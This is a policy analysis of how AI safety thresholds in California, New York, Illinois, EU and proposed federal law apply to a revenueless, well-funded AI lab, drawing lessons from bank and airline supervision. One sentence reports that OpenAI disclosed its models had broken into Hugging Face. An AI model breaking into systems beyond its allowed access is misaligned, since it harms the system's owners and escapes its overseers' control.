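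2 × 10^26 / (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

and ends in late January 2027. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the computing power costs about $280 million.

### Laws already passed

California's SB 53 has two thresholds. A company becomes a frontier developer when it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and any computing power the company still intends to use, so the example company qualified on 1 October, about eight weeks before its running total passed 10^26. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, the category with most of the duties, only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

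Illinois copied both thresholds in SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted such laws. California's rules took effect in January 2026, New York's follow in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. A Utah bill with the same two thresholds failed in the state senate after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

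When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, it based the threshold on training costs rather than revenue. The act covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In 2026 the state replaced the $100 million cost test with California's $500 million revenue test. The example company would have come under the original act's full rules by late January 2027 at the latest, when it finishes training. Under the amended act, it will have only a frontier developer's few duties until it has had a year of revenue above $500 million.

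The EU's AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models. The example company passed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after less than six days of training, but the Act probably does not cover the model while the company uses it only for research.

### Bills and proposals

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but its members have proposed several thresholds. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft, like the state laws, sets a $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Unlike the state laws, it also has a revenue test for ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company that had less than $50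 million in revenue the previous year would have no reporting duties, however large its models were.

The LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* pointed out that Ilya Sutskever's lab, Safe Superintelligence, had raised more than $3 billion and could have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations without having to tell anyone. One commentator called this gap the "Ilya loophole".

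The sponsors changed the test when they turned the core of the draft into a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, has three tiers:

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No test | No test |
| Large | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
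| Very large | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. But it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and one of those models was unreleased.

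Several proposals would cover a company before it had any sales. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. Its rules would apply to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a threshold of $100 million in training spending. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, have suggested $1 billion in AI spending, and they would count planned spending as well as past spending.

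Representative Pramila Jayapal would base the threshold on company valuation. Under the framework she released in October, AI companies valued at $1 billion or more could operate only with Congress's approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Here is how the example company would fare under each of these rules in December 2026:

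| Rule or proposal | Does it reach the company at all? | Do the fullest duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, since training began | No, revenue too low |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | Yes, by the end of training | Yes, by the end of training |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Yes, from January 2027 | No, revenue too low |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, once in effect | No, revenue too low |
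| EU AI Act | Only if it puts the model on the EU market | Only if it puts the model on the EU market |
| Great American AI Act draft | No, revenue too low | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes | No, revenue too low |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, nothing on sale | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes, through spending | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Yes, through training cost | Yes |
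| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Yes, through spending | Yes |
| Jayapal's charter | Yes, through valuation | Yes |

Every American rule that imposes its fullest duties only on companies with enough revenue exempts the company from those duties, even though it is training a model twice as large as the frontier threshold. The rules and proposals that apply to it in full use spending or valuation to decide which companies they cover, with no additional revenue requirement.

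Two newer bills would give the government stronger powers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier labs" but gives no threshold. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

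*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers in these bills. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. If SAFE's threshold did not depend on revenue, the bill could cover the example company before it had a product, while MONITOR's approval rule would matter only once the company wanted to release a model.

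### Can a company without revenue leave FRONTIER's lowest tier?

The FRONTIER Act would narrow the loophole by giving any company that trains a large enough model some duties from the start. The company would have to report serious incidents, and the Commerce Department could order it to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

But the rules for the lowest tier would still reveal little about a secretive lab. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a frontier developer must publish a report on a model when deploying it, but the requirements for a safety framework, an annual audit and registration apply only to the large tier and above. A lab in the lowest tier that released nothing and had no incidents would not have to publish anything, and its name would not appear on the public register.

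A company without revenue could not move up to the large tier, because that requires passing both the revenue test and the spending test. The example company passes $1 billion in spending after ten months, but it would remain in the lowest tier even if it spent $10 billion without earning revenue.

The revenue of affiliates counts, so a lab that belonged to a large corporation could qualify through its owner's revenue. Oddly, the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that might leave out a parent that owns the lab directly. The revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control would not count, however large it was.

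The other exception is interest, which may or may not count because the bill's definitions do not explain what "gross revenues" include. A company with $3 billion in the bank would earn about $120 million a year at an interest rate of 4%, less as it spent the money. If interest counts, the example company would pass $50 million within about half a year and move up to the large tier without selling anything. If only sales count, it could stay in the lowest tier indefinitely. Lawmakers could define the term in one sentence, but a better solution would be to put a company in the large tier if it has either $50 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending. Anthropic's framework already uses "or" between its thresholds.

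The July text also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. When setting them, officials must consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. If those advances allowed a company to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the department could not lower the compute threshold to cover that model. The European Commission can move the EU's compute threshold in either direction. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature.

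The tiers may still change. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would keep state laws with stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the bill's text had not been published.

### How much delay the previous calendar year adds

Suppose the example company starts selling access to its model on 1 July 2027 and earns $80 million a month. By the end of that year it has earned $480 million, just below the state laws' threshold. It earns $960 million in 2028 but does not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2029. By then it has sold $1.44 billion of AI services.

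| Test | Date the company first meets it |
|---|---|
| $1 billion valuation | March 2026 |
| $1 billion of AI spending, spent or planned | When it adopts its budget, perhaps spring 2026 |
| Start of a run above 10^26 operations | 1 October 2026 |
| 10^25 operations performed | 6 October 2026 |
| $100 million of computing power for training | Mid-November 2026 |
| $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending, checked monthly | 1 August 2027 |
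| $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2029 |

The state laws' fullest duties take effect 27 months after the training run began. If the company's exposure doubled every year, it would by then be almost five times what it was at the start of the run.

The calendar-year rule accounts for 11 of those months. A rule based on sales over the previous 12 months, checked on the first of each month, would cover the company on 1 February 2028, when those sales totalled $560 million. The delay also depends on the launch date. If the company had begun selling at the same rate in January 2027, it would have counted as large under the state laws a year after launch, instead of 18 months after a July launch.

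A calendar year is practical because companies already prepare annual accounts and would know on 1 January which rules apply for the next 12 months. With a monthly check, a company with irregular sales could move in and out of the rules several times a year. Lawmakers could avoid that by keeping a company covered for a fixed period after it qualifies. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window has a similar effect, since a few bad months make little difference to figures covering three years of revenue and spending.

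### Who each measure catches by mistake, and how companies can avoid it

A revenue threshold rarely covers the wrong companies when a law combines it with a compute threshold. A large retailer could train a big, harmless model, but few would. The main error is missing companies with capable models but few sales. A company can also delay revenue deliberately, for example by giving its model away for a year, so that more people use the model while the company stays below the threshold. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder to hide sales in a separate company.

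**Training compute** has the advantage that a developer must plan it in advance. Its weakness is that, over time, the same number of operations costs less and produces a more capable model. At the prices used here, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 about $14 million. A well-funded startup can afford the smaller sum today. If the price per operation halved every two years, 10^26 operations would cost about $35 million in four years.

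Anthropic's draft bill reportedly treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, argues that it will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is weaker if the bill keeps the revenue and spending thresholds from Anthropic's framework, because a startup that earns less than $500 million and spends less than $1 billion would then stay outside the bill however much computation it uses to train its models.

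A compute threshold can also miss small but dangerous models. Distillation makes this more likely, because training the new model takes far fewer operations than training the model it learns from. New York's original act addressed this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power. California and the FRONTIER Act count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by calling part of the training something else.

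Regulators also depend on the developer's own count of the computing power it used. The supplier of that computing power could check the count, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's failed SB 1047 would have covered computing providers too.

A **spending** threshold would cover the example company before its model is finished, and spending is harder to hide than computing operations because accountants check the books. The FRONTIER Act counts what a company pays or owes for AI development regardless of how it records the expense, so a company cannot get below $1 billion by treating chips as a long-term asset. But a chip maker might give a lab computing power in return for shares, and it is not clear that this would count as an amount "paid or incurred". The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by pricing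 the computing power at cloud rates.

The FRONTIER Act's total also includes spending on security and evaluation, so a company just below $1 billion could postpone some safety spending to stay out of the large tier. This incentive is probably weak, because chips and researchers' pay are likely to make up most of the total, but Congress could remove it by not counting safety spending. A regulator would get the earliest warning from planned spending, but it would need access to budgets. Startups also often announce plans they cannot fund, so a signed computing contract is better evidence than a budget.

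A **valuation** threshold covers a fast-growing company sooner than other thresholds would, because investors set the valuation when they provide the money. It also covers many companies by mistake. Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", so a $1 billion firm that sells scheduling software built on someone else's model might need an act of Congress to operate.

A company can also easily influence its valuation. It can raise the figure by promising new investors extra protection, as Square did, so a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could offer them less protection and a lower share price. It could also raise money through convertible notes, which turn into shares later at a price set in the next round. The amount of cash raised is harder to manipulate. The example company's $3 billion would pay for about ten training runs like its current one if it spent money on nothing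 else.

**Headcount** is the slowest measure to reflect growth at this kind of company. SSI still had only a few dozen employees after two years. Companies can also stay under a headcount threshold by using contractors. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, an unusually large number of firms have 49.

### Why the EU would call this company medium-sized

Headcount still affects how the EU treats AI developers. Under the AI Act's preamble, small and medium-sized companies, including startups, should have simpler ways to comply. The preamble uses a 2003 definition that covers companies with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in annual turnover or no more than €43 million in total assets.

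The example company has billions of dollars in assets, far above the asset limit. But it has no turnover, so it meets the turnover limit, and a company needs to meet only one of the two. Its 60 staff put it above the limit of 50 for small companies, so it is medium-sized. A company valued at $30 billion could therefore ask for simpler ways to comply. This would not exempt it from the rules for models with systemic risk, since the 10^25 threshold applies to companies of every size.

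The definition also lets a company that grows past the limits keep its status until it has exceeded them for two accounting periods in a row. If the example company begins selling in July 2027, it exceeds both financial limits in 2027 and 2028. It would lose its medium-sized status after closing its accounts for 2028, at about the time the American state laws would begin to treat it as large. The rule keeps an ordinary firm from changing category because of one good year, but an AI developer could train several generations of models in two years.

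A company can lose the status sooner if a large corporation, other than a venture fund or similar investor, owns 25% or more of it, because part of the corporation's staff and finances then count towards the limits. A chip maker's 10% stake would not have this effect.

### Competition law has counted value before

Competition authorities faced the same problem when Facebook agreed to buy the messaging company WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014. WhatsApp had about 450 million users and roughly 50 employees, but its 2013 revenue was about $10 million. The EU decides which mergers to review mainly by the companies' revenue, and WhatsApp's was too low. The European Commission examined the deal only because several countries' own laws covered it and Facebook asked for a single EU review. The Commission approved the deal that October.

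Germany closed the gap in its own law in 2017 by letting its competition authority review a merger in which the target has little turnover if the buyer pays more than €400 million. The target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and the companies must meet some turnover tests, which exclude deals with little connection to the country. Austria adopted a similar rule the same year, with a threshold of €200 million.

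A merger price is better evidence than a startup's valuation because the buyer actually pays it for the whole company, while a valuation is based on what investors pay for a small stake. The closest equivalent to a merger price is therefore the amount of money raised, which investors also actually pay.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, goes further and uses a company's value as a continuing test. The law presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets both a financial test and a user test. The financial test requires either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The user test requires at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, normally for three years.

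The value test applies to private companies too. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, argued that its value came mostly from its business in China and was weak evidence of its strength in Europe. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in July 2024, reasoning that a high value together with so many European users showed that the company could earn money from those users.

The Digital Markets Act supports using a company's value as an alternative to revenue, since a company may become powerful before its sales catch up. It does not support using value alone, because lawmakers paired value with the number of users out of concern about power over users. For AI risk, the equivalent of user numbers is the size or ability of the company's models. By that reasoning, a rule meant to cover the example company should apply when a company has done a large training run and also meets one of several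 financial thresholds, such as revenue, spending or cash raised. However, the Act's €75 billion threshold is too high for a neolab, and its three-year condition on users would be far too slow.

### Sparing startups

Supporters of revenue thresholds want the rules to apply to companies that are able to comply with them. Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said it recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His office also said in *Franklin Celebrates Introduction Of Frontier Act To Advance American AI Leadership* that startups and smaller innovators should be able to compete without unnecessary federal regulation.

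The argument has a sound economic basis, because much of the cost of following safety rules is fixed. A company needs lawyers, testers and auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but half the total budget of a lab that has $10 million. Rules that small companies could not afford would leave the market to the largest ones, and a few dominant developers might be harder for governments to control. Large developers also have a reason to favour rules that burden their rivals, and this applies to Anthropic when it drafts a bill.

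Revenue is also a rough measure of exposure, because a company with large sales usually has many customers, each of whom could misuse its models. Regulators can check revenue easily, since tax authorities and auditors already do, and the company does not have to reveal how it trains its models.

A compute or spending threshold already exempts most startups, which weakens the argument. Few small companies can spend $280 million on one training run, and a lab with a $10 million budget would be far below a $1 billion spending threshold. Judging by WilmerHale's count of billion-dollar funding rounds, a threshold at that level would bring only a handful more AI companies under the rules each year.

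The cost would be small for the companies it did add. Ten people paid the top salary in xAI's advertisement for a safety job would cost $4.4 million a year, less than 0.4% of the example company's AI spending. Even if the other costs of following the rules were four times as high, the total would stay below 2%.

Exempting rich neolabs may not do much for competition either. It would help SSI, which Nvidia and Alphabet already back, but a small competitor with its own ideas and little money would be exempt anyway under almost any of these tests.

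Revenue is more useful for deciding when to add duties that depend on customers, such as monitoring for misuse. It is a poor threshold for requiring security measures or testing before internal use, because a company needs both as soon as the model exists.

The strongest objection is that a young lab may lack the staff to comply, even if it has the money. A lab with 60 staff may have only a few people who could write a safety framework or explain its research to an auditor, and they are probably the same people who lead the research. As Penrose's theory predicts, the company cannot quickly hire more of them. This is a good reason to give the company few duties at first, but those duties can begin before it has any revenue.

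## How bank and airline supervisors have handled fast growth

Bank supervisors have long given small banks few duties and added more as the banks grow. Some banks have grown through these steps faster than their supervisors planned for, and aviation regulators have had the same problem with new airlines.

Banks that grow fast tend to have more trouble later. In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (2018), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz sorted listed American banks between 1973 and 2014 by their loan growth over three years, then compared the fastest-growing quarter of banks with the slowest-growing quarter over the next three years. The fast-growing banks' shares did significantly worse, and the banks also earned less on their assets and had to set aside more money for bad loans. Mergers did not explain the difference.

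If investors had understood the risk while the banks were growing, share prices would have reflected it then and would not have lagged later. Fahlenbrach and colleagues conclude that bankers, analysts and investors were too optimistic about the loans. A supervisor therefore cannot rely on a company's market value to reveal such risk. The study does not show whether the fast growers had overstretched their staff or had accepted worse borrowers. Its finding is also an average, so many fast-growing banks came to no harm.

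### Silicon Valley Bank grew faster than its supervision

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology startups and their investors. It had $18 million in assets in 1983 and grew gradually until 2019, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Then startups raised record sums and deposited them at SVB. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, a summary of its own April 2023 review.

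Silicon Valley Bank put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises banks in groups by size. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) moved from the regional group to the large-bank group in February 2021, when it crossed $100 billion in assets. The threshold had been $50 billion until 2018, and the Fed's decision to raise it delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. The hours scheduled for supervising SVB also fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Fed's review.

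The stricter rules did not take effect as soon as the bank's assets passed $100 billion. Several of them depended on its average assets, which passed that level only in June 2021, and each rule then had its own transition period.

| Requirement | When it applied to SVB |
|---|---|
| Monthly reports on liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly) | January 2022 |
| First capital plan | April 2022 |
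| Liquidity stress tests run by the bank to the Fed's standard | July 2022 |
| *SVB fails* | *10 March 2023* |
| Reduced version of the Fed's minimum liquidity ratio | October 2023 |
| First stress test run by the Fed | 2024 |
| Extra capital based on that test | October 2024 |

By the time the first of these requirements applied to SVB, the bank was already twice the threshold at which the Fed considered a bank large. An SVB director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. The Fed's timetable allowed for such a lag, but it suited a bank that grew past that threshold slowly and then stayed near it.

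The rules that did apply gave supervisors a warning, because SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests from July 2022. Its managers planned to raise more funding but did not finish doing so, and they switched to less cautious assumptions in the tests, which hid part of the shortfall. The shortfall broke a Fed regulation, and the review concluded that supervisors should have demanded immediate action. Instead, they accepted the bank's description of it as "operational".

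When SVB moved to a different supervisory group, it also got a new team of supervisors. The Federal Reserve found that nobody had planned the handover, so the new team formed only after the move. In March 2021, the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people to make a team of 20, and it got approval in June. In December 2022, it still had only 15 full-time staff on the bank. The team started late partly because Fed leaders did not want supervisors to apply large-bank standards to a bank that was still below the size threshold, even one that was obviously about to cross it.

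The old team finished its yearly ratings first, and rated SVB's holding company satisfactory in July 2021. By November the new team had found six problems with how the bank managed liquidity and was considering a failing grade for governance. Supervisors decided that they lacked the evidence to overturn a rating only a few months old. The Fed's headquarters allowed a six-month delay, and supervisors downgraded the company in August 2022, eighteen months after SVB had crossed the size threshold. Officials then spent more than seven months on an informal enforcement agreement, which was still a draft when the bank failed.

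SVB had 31 open supervisory findings by then, about three times as many as similar banks. In a July 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, an official concluded from this that "more findings do not equal better supervision". The Fed's headquarters had not noticed the problem either, and rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, has taken the former leaders of the failed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) to court for mismanagement. *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the former finance chief testified that the bank had consistently received satisfactory ratings. If a supervisor rates a fast-growing company generously, the company's leaders may later use those ratings in their defence.

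The Federal Reserve calculated that, under the rules in force before 2019, SVB would have been about $14 billion short of the required liquid assets in February 2023. That shortfall would have forced the bank to act, but it was only a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. The reduced version of the same rule, due that October, would not have helped even if the Fed had applied it early, because SVB would have passed with about 102% of the requirement. A lighter rule for a company in transition is of little use if the company can meet it while in serious danger.

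The Fed's reviews have since reached different conclusions about the causes. The 2023 review, under Michael Barr, found that the looser rules were partly to blame, as was a change in attitude under an earlier head of supervision, Randal Quarles. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting, although no written policy required it. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned a new review from a consulting firm and announced its preliminary findings in September 2026, as reported in NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). The new review found that the fault lay with a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and not with the 2018 changes or Quarles.

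Neither review is free of politics. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the consulting firm appeared to have close ties to Quarles and that Bowman herself had voted for the 2019 rules. The Fed published the findings without the full report. But both reviews agree that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses long before the collapse and did not make the bank fix them. The new review dates this to March 2022, a year before the failure. Fed examiners can now raise concerns directly with senior supervisors in monthly reports.

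Signature Bank, which regulators closed two days after SVB, had also grown fast, by 175% in four years, according to JD Supra. Barr said afterwards that the Fed needed to watch fast-growing banks for the risks they might pose, regardless of their size.

### Limits on new customers at N26, Monzo and Starling

Some supervisors have tried to slow a company down until its controls catch up. The clearest case is N26, a German bank that works through a phone app. In 2021 it was signing up about 170,000 customers a month, and its money-laundering checks were not keeping pace. BaFin, the German financial regulator, fined it €4.25 million and limited its growth. News of the limit came the same week N26 announced a $900 million funding round at a $9 billion valuation, according to Finextra.

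BaFin (2021) published an order on 9 November limiting N26 to 50,000 new customers a month, less than a third of the bank's recent rate. It also limited N26's mortgage lending, set deadlines for fixing the bank's risk management and appointed a special commissioner to monitor the work. BaFin attributed the shortcomings to the bank's substantial growth.

BaFin raised N26's growth limit to 60,000 in 2023 and ended it on 1 June 2024, after more than two and a half years. N26 attributed this to "close exchange" with the regulator about financial crime, and said it had spent more than €100 million on compliance, infrastructure and staff over two years. The special commissioner stayed until the end of 2024, according to Financial IT's *N26 Welcomes BaFin’s Lift of Its Growth Restriction* (2024).

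No breach of the limit has become public, though N26 may still have exceeded it. N26 did break other rules while the limit was in place. Weeks before lifting it, BaFin fined the bank €9.2 million because in 2022 it had systematically filed reports of suspected money laundering late, Finextra reported. The repairs also did not fix all of N26's problems. EuroNeobanks, a comparison site and not a strong source, lists a second special monitor and a ban on new Dutch mortgages in December 2025.

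The limit on new customers probably did more than the fines to make N26 spend money on compliance. The 2021 fine was about half a percent of what N26 had just raised, whereas the limit kept it from adding as many as 120,000 more customers a month for as long as the problems lasted. Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024) attributes both the bank's stalled growth and its compliance spending to the limit.

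Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) chose a narrower restriction for two similar banks. One of them, Monzo, grew from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to over 5.8 million in 2022. In August 2020 the FCA ordered an independent review of Monzo's controls and barred it from opening accounts for high-risk customers, but let it keep signing up everyone else. Monzo still opened more than 34,000 high-risk accounts by June 2022, according to MPA's *Bank penalised for inadequate financial crime controls and regulatory breaches*.

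Starling Bank grew from around 47,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In 2021 it accepted a restriction on opening accounts for high-risk customers, which it repeatedly broke, according to Mortgage Solutions (2025). It opened about 54,000 accounts for 49,000 of these customers, according to the FCA's 2024 notice.

| | N26 | Monzo | Starling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 50,000 new customers a month, later 60,000 | No new high-risk customers | No new high-risk customers |
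| Start | Autumn 2021 | August 2020 | 2021 |
| Did the bank obey? | No known breach | No, over 34,000 accounts | No, about 54,000 accounts |
| Fines for weak controls or breaches | €4.25 million and €9.2 million | £21.1 million | £29 million |

Whether the banks complied may have depended more on what each regulator required than on their attitudes. N26 had to count new customers and stop at a set number, which any bank can do. Monzo and Starling had to identify high-risk customers as they signed up. Monzo had to do this with the same risk-assessment system whose inadequacy had led the FCA to impose the restriction.

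The British penalties also came late. The FCA fined Monzo in July 2025, three years after the last of the breaches, when the bank had 13 million customers. Its chief executive said the problems were "firmly in the past" (Fortune, 2025). It was the FCA's tenth such fine on a bank in four years, so the earlier ones had not been much of a deterrent. The regulator seems to have agreed. According to Linklaters' *FCA fines Monzo £21m for failing to ensure its financial crime systems*, it raised the part of the penalty for breaking the restriction more than twelvefold, to £10 million before a discount for settling, which works out at about £300 for each forbidden account.

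Starling was still trying to get out of its restriction in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Starling CEO Departing After 2 Years With Digital Bank* (2026). The restriction was a temporary measure, but it had lasted about five years by then.

### Closer supervision for new banks

Regulators can also act before growth becomes a problem. In the United States, the FDIC supervises a newly insured bank more closely for a fixed period, traditionally three years. It examines the bank more often and has normally required core capital of at least 8% of assets, compared with the 5% that an established bank needs, among other requirements, to count as well capitalised. The bank also needs permission for major changes to its business plan, so it cannot suddenly become much larger or riskier than the business the FDIC approved.

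In August 2009 the FDIC reported that banks less than seven years old were over-represented among the failures of the financial crisis, and that most of these had failed between their fourth and seventh years. It extended its period of closer supervision for new banks from three years to seven. In 2016 it went back to three, after several years in which hardly anyone had started a bank. Low interest rates and a weak economy had discouraged founders, and the longer period may have too, but it is hard to separate the effects.

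*The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks* (Lee and Yom, 2016) followed the roughly 1,000 American banks founded between 2000 and 2008. About 13% failed in the crisis and its aftermath, compared with about 5% of small established banks. The new banks were riskier even though regulators supervised them more closely, but nobody knows how many more would have failed without that supervision.

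Since 2013, Britain has let new banks start with restrictions, in a phase called mobilisation. The regulator grants a licence but limits the bank to £50,000 in total deposits, and the bank has up to a year to finish hiring, raise the rest of its capital and get its systems working. This solves a problem for founders, who struggle to attract investors and staff without a licence but cannot get a full licence without money and staff. It also means that very little of depositors' money is at risk while the bank builds its controls.

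Monzo went through this phase, receiving a restricted licence in August 2016 and a full one in April 2017. The failings for which the FCA fined it began only eighteen months later, in October 2018. Its controls had presumably been good enough for the small bank that the regulator inspected, but the bank then grew almost tenfold. Dangerous growth can come at any age, so special treatment for new companies can miss it. No such rule would have covered SVB, which was more than 35 years old when its growth took off.

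### ValuJet

ValuJet, a low-fare American airline, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft. By the spring of 1996 it had about fifty, most of them old, and it paid contractors to do much of the heavy maintenance. For a time it was very profitable.

In February 1996 an internal Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysis suggested that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet immediately, which would have made the airline prove again that it was fit to fly. The FAA instead stepped up its inspections and told ValuJet to get approval before adding aircraft or cities.

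On 11 May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had packed oxygen generators that looked used but were still live, and ValuJet had carried them in the hold. These generators become extremely hot when they go off. The growth limit, then about three months old, stopped the airline from expanding but did nothing about the fifty aircraft already flying or the contractors working on them.

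The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, published its findings in *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997). It named three causes: SabreTech had not prepared and labelled the generators properly, ValuJet had not supervised its contractor, and the FAA had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. It also criticised the FAA for failing to monitor ValuJet's maintenance and for doing too little after earlier fires involving oxygen generators. The NTSB did not list rapid growth as a cause, but growth is relevant to the second one, because an airline that relies on outside firms needs experienced people to check them, and ValuJet was adding more than one aircraft a month.

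The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and is now the Government Accountability Office, compared the safety records of new and established airlines from 1990 to 1994 in *New Airlines Illustrate Long-Standing Problems in FAA's Inspection Program* (1996). As a group, the new airlines had higher rates of accidents, incidents and FAA enforcement actions, and their incident and enforcement rates were highest in their first years. Accidents were rare in both groups, so the accident comparison is the least reliable. Likely reasons for the difference included fleets that grew faster than the airlines could handle, a mixture of old aircraft, and maintenance by contractors. The GAO also found long-standing problems at the FAA, including undertrained inspectors and unreliable data for deciding which airlines to inspect.

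The response came in several parts:

- ValuJet stopped flying in June 1996 under an agreement with the FAA. It returned at the end of September with a much smaller fleet.
- The FAA decided to inspect new airlines more closely for their first five years, and to use specialist teams when certifying them.
- Regulators banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger flights in 1996. In 1998 the FAA gave airlines three years to fit fire detection and suppression in the holds concerned.
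- Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's main duties, because critics saw a conflict with safety.

The grounding has no parallel in the banking cases. BaFin and the FCA let N26, Monzo and Starling keep all their existing customers while they fixed their problems. The FAA made ValuJet shrink and let it grow again only as it showed that it could run the smaller airline safely. The agency already had this power in February but used it only after 110 people had died.

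### What carries over to AI developers

The lesson that applies most directly to AI regulation is that the supervisors themselves were slow to act. SVB tripled in size in two years, which is slower than doubling every year, and the Fed had supervised it for two decades, yet the Fed still took eighteen months to change the bank's rating. An AI regulator would be newer, and the companies it watched might grow faster, so it would have to assign staff to a developer before the developer crossed a threshold. This is harder when duties increase sharply at the threshold, because officials hesitate to ask anything of developers still below it.

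Regulators who limit an AI company's growth would also have to choose what to count. A developer whose tests are unreliable cannot dependably obey an order not to release dangerous models, just as Monzo could not dependably turn away high-risk customers. It can obey a limit on how many chips it uses or how many customers it accepts. But a limit on customers, like N26's, would not prevent the theft of an AI company's models or accidents during internal use. A limit on training larger models is a closer equivalent, although, as the ValuJet crash suggests, a developer could still do serious damage with the models it already has.

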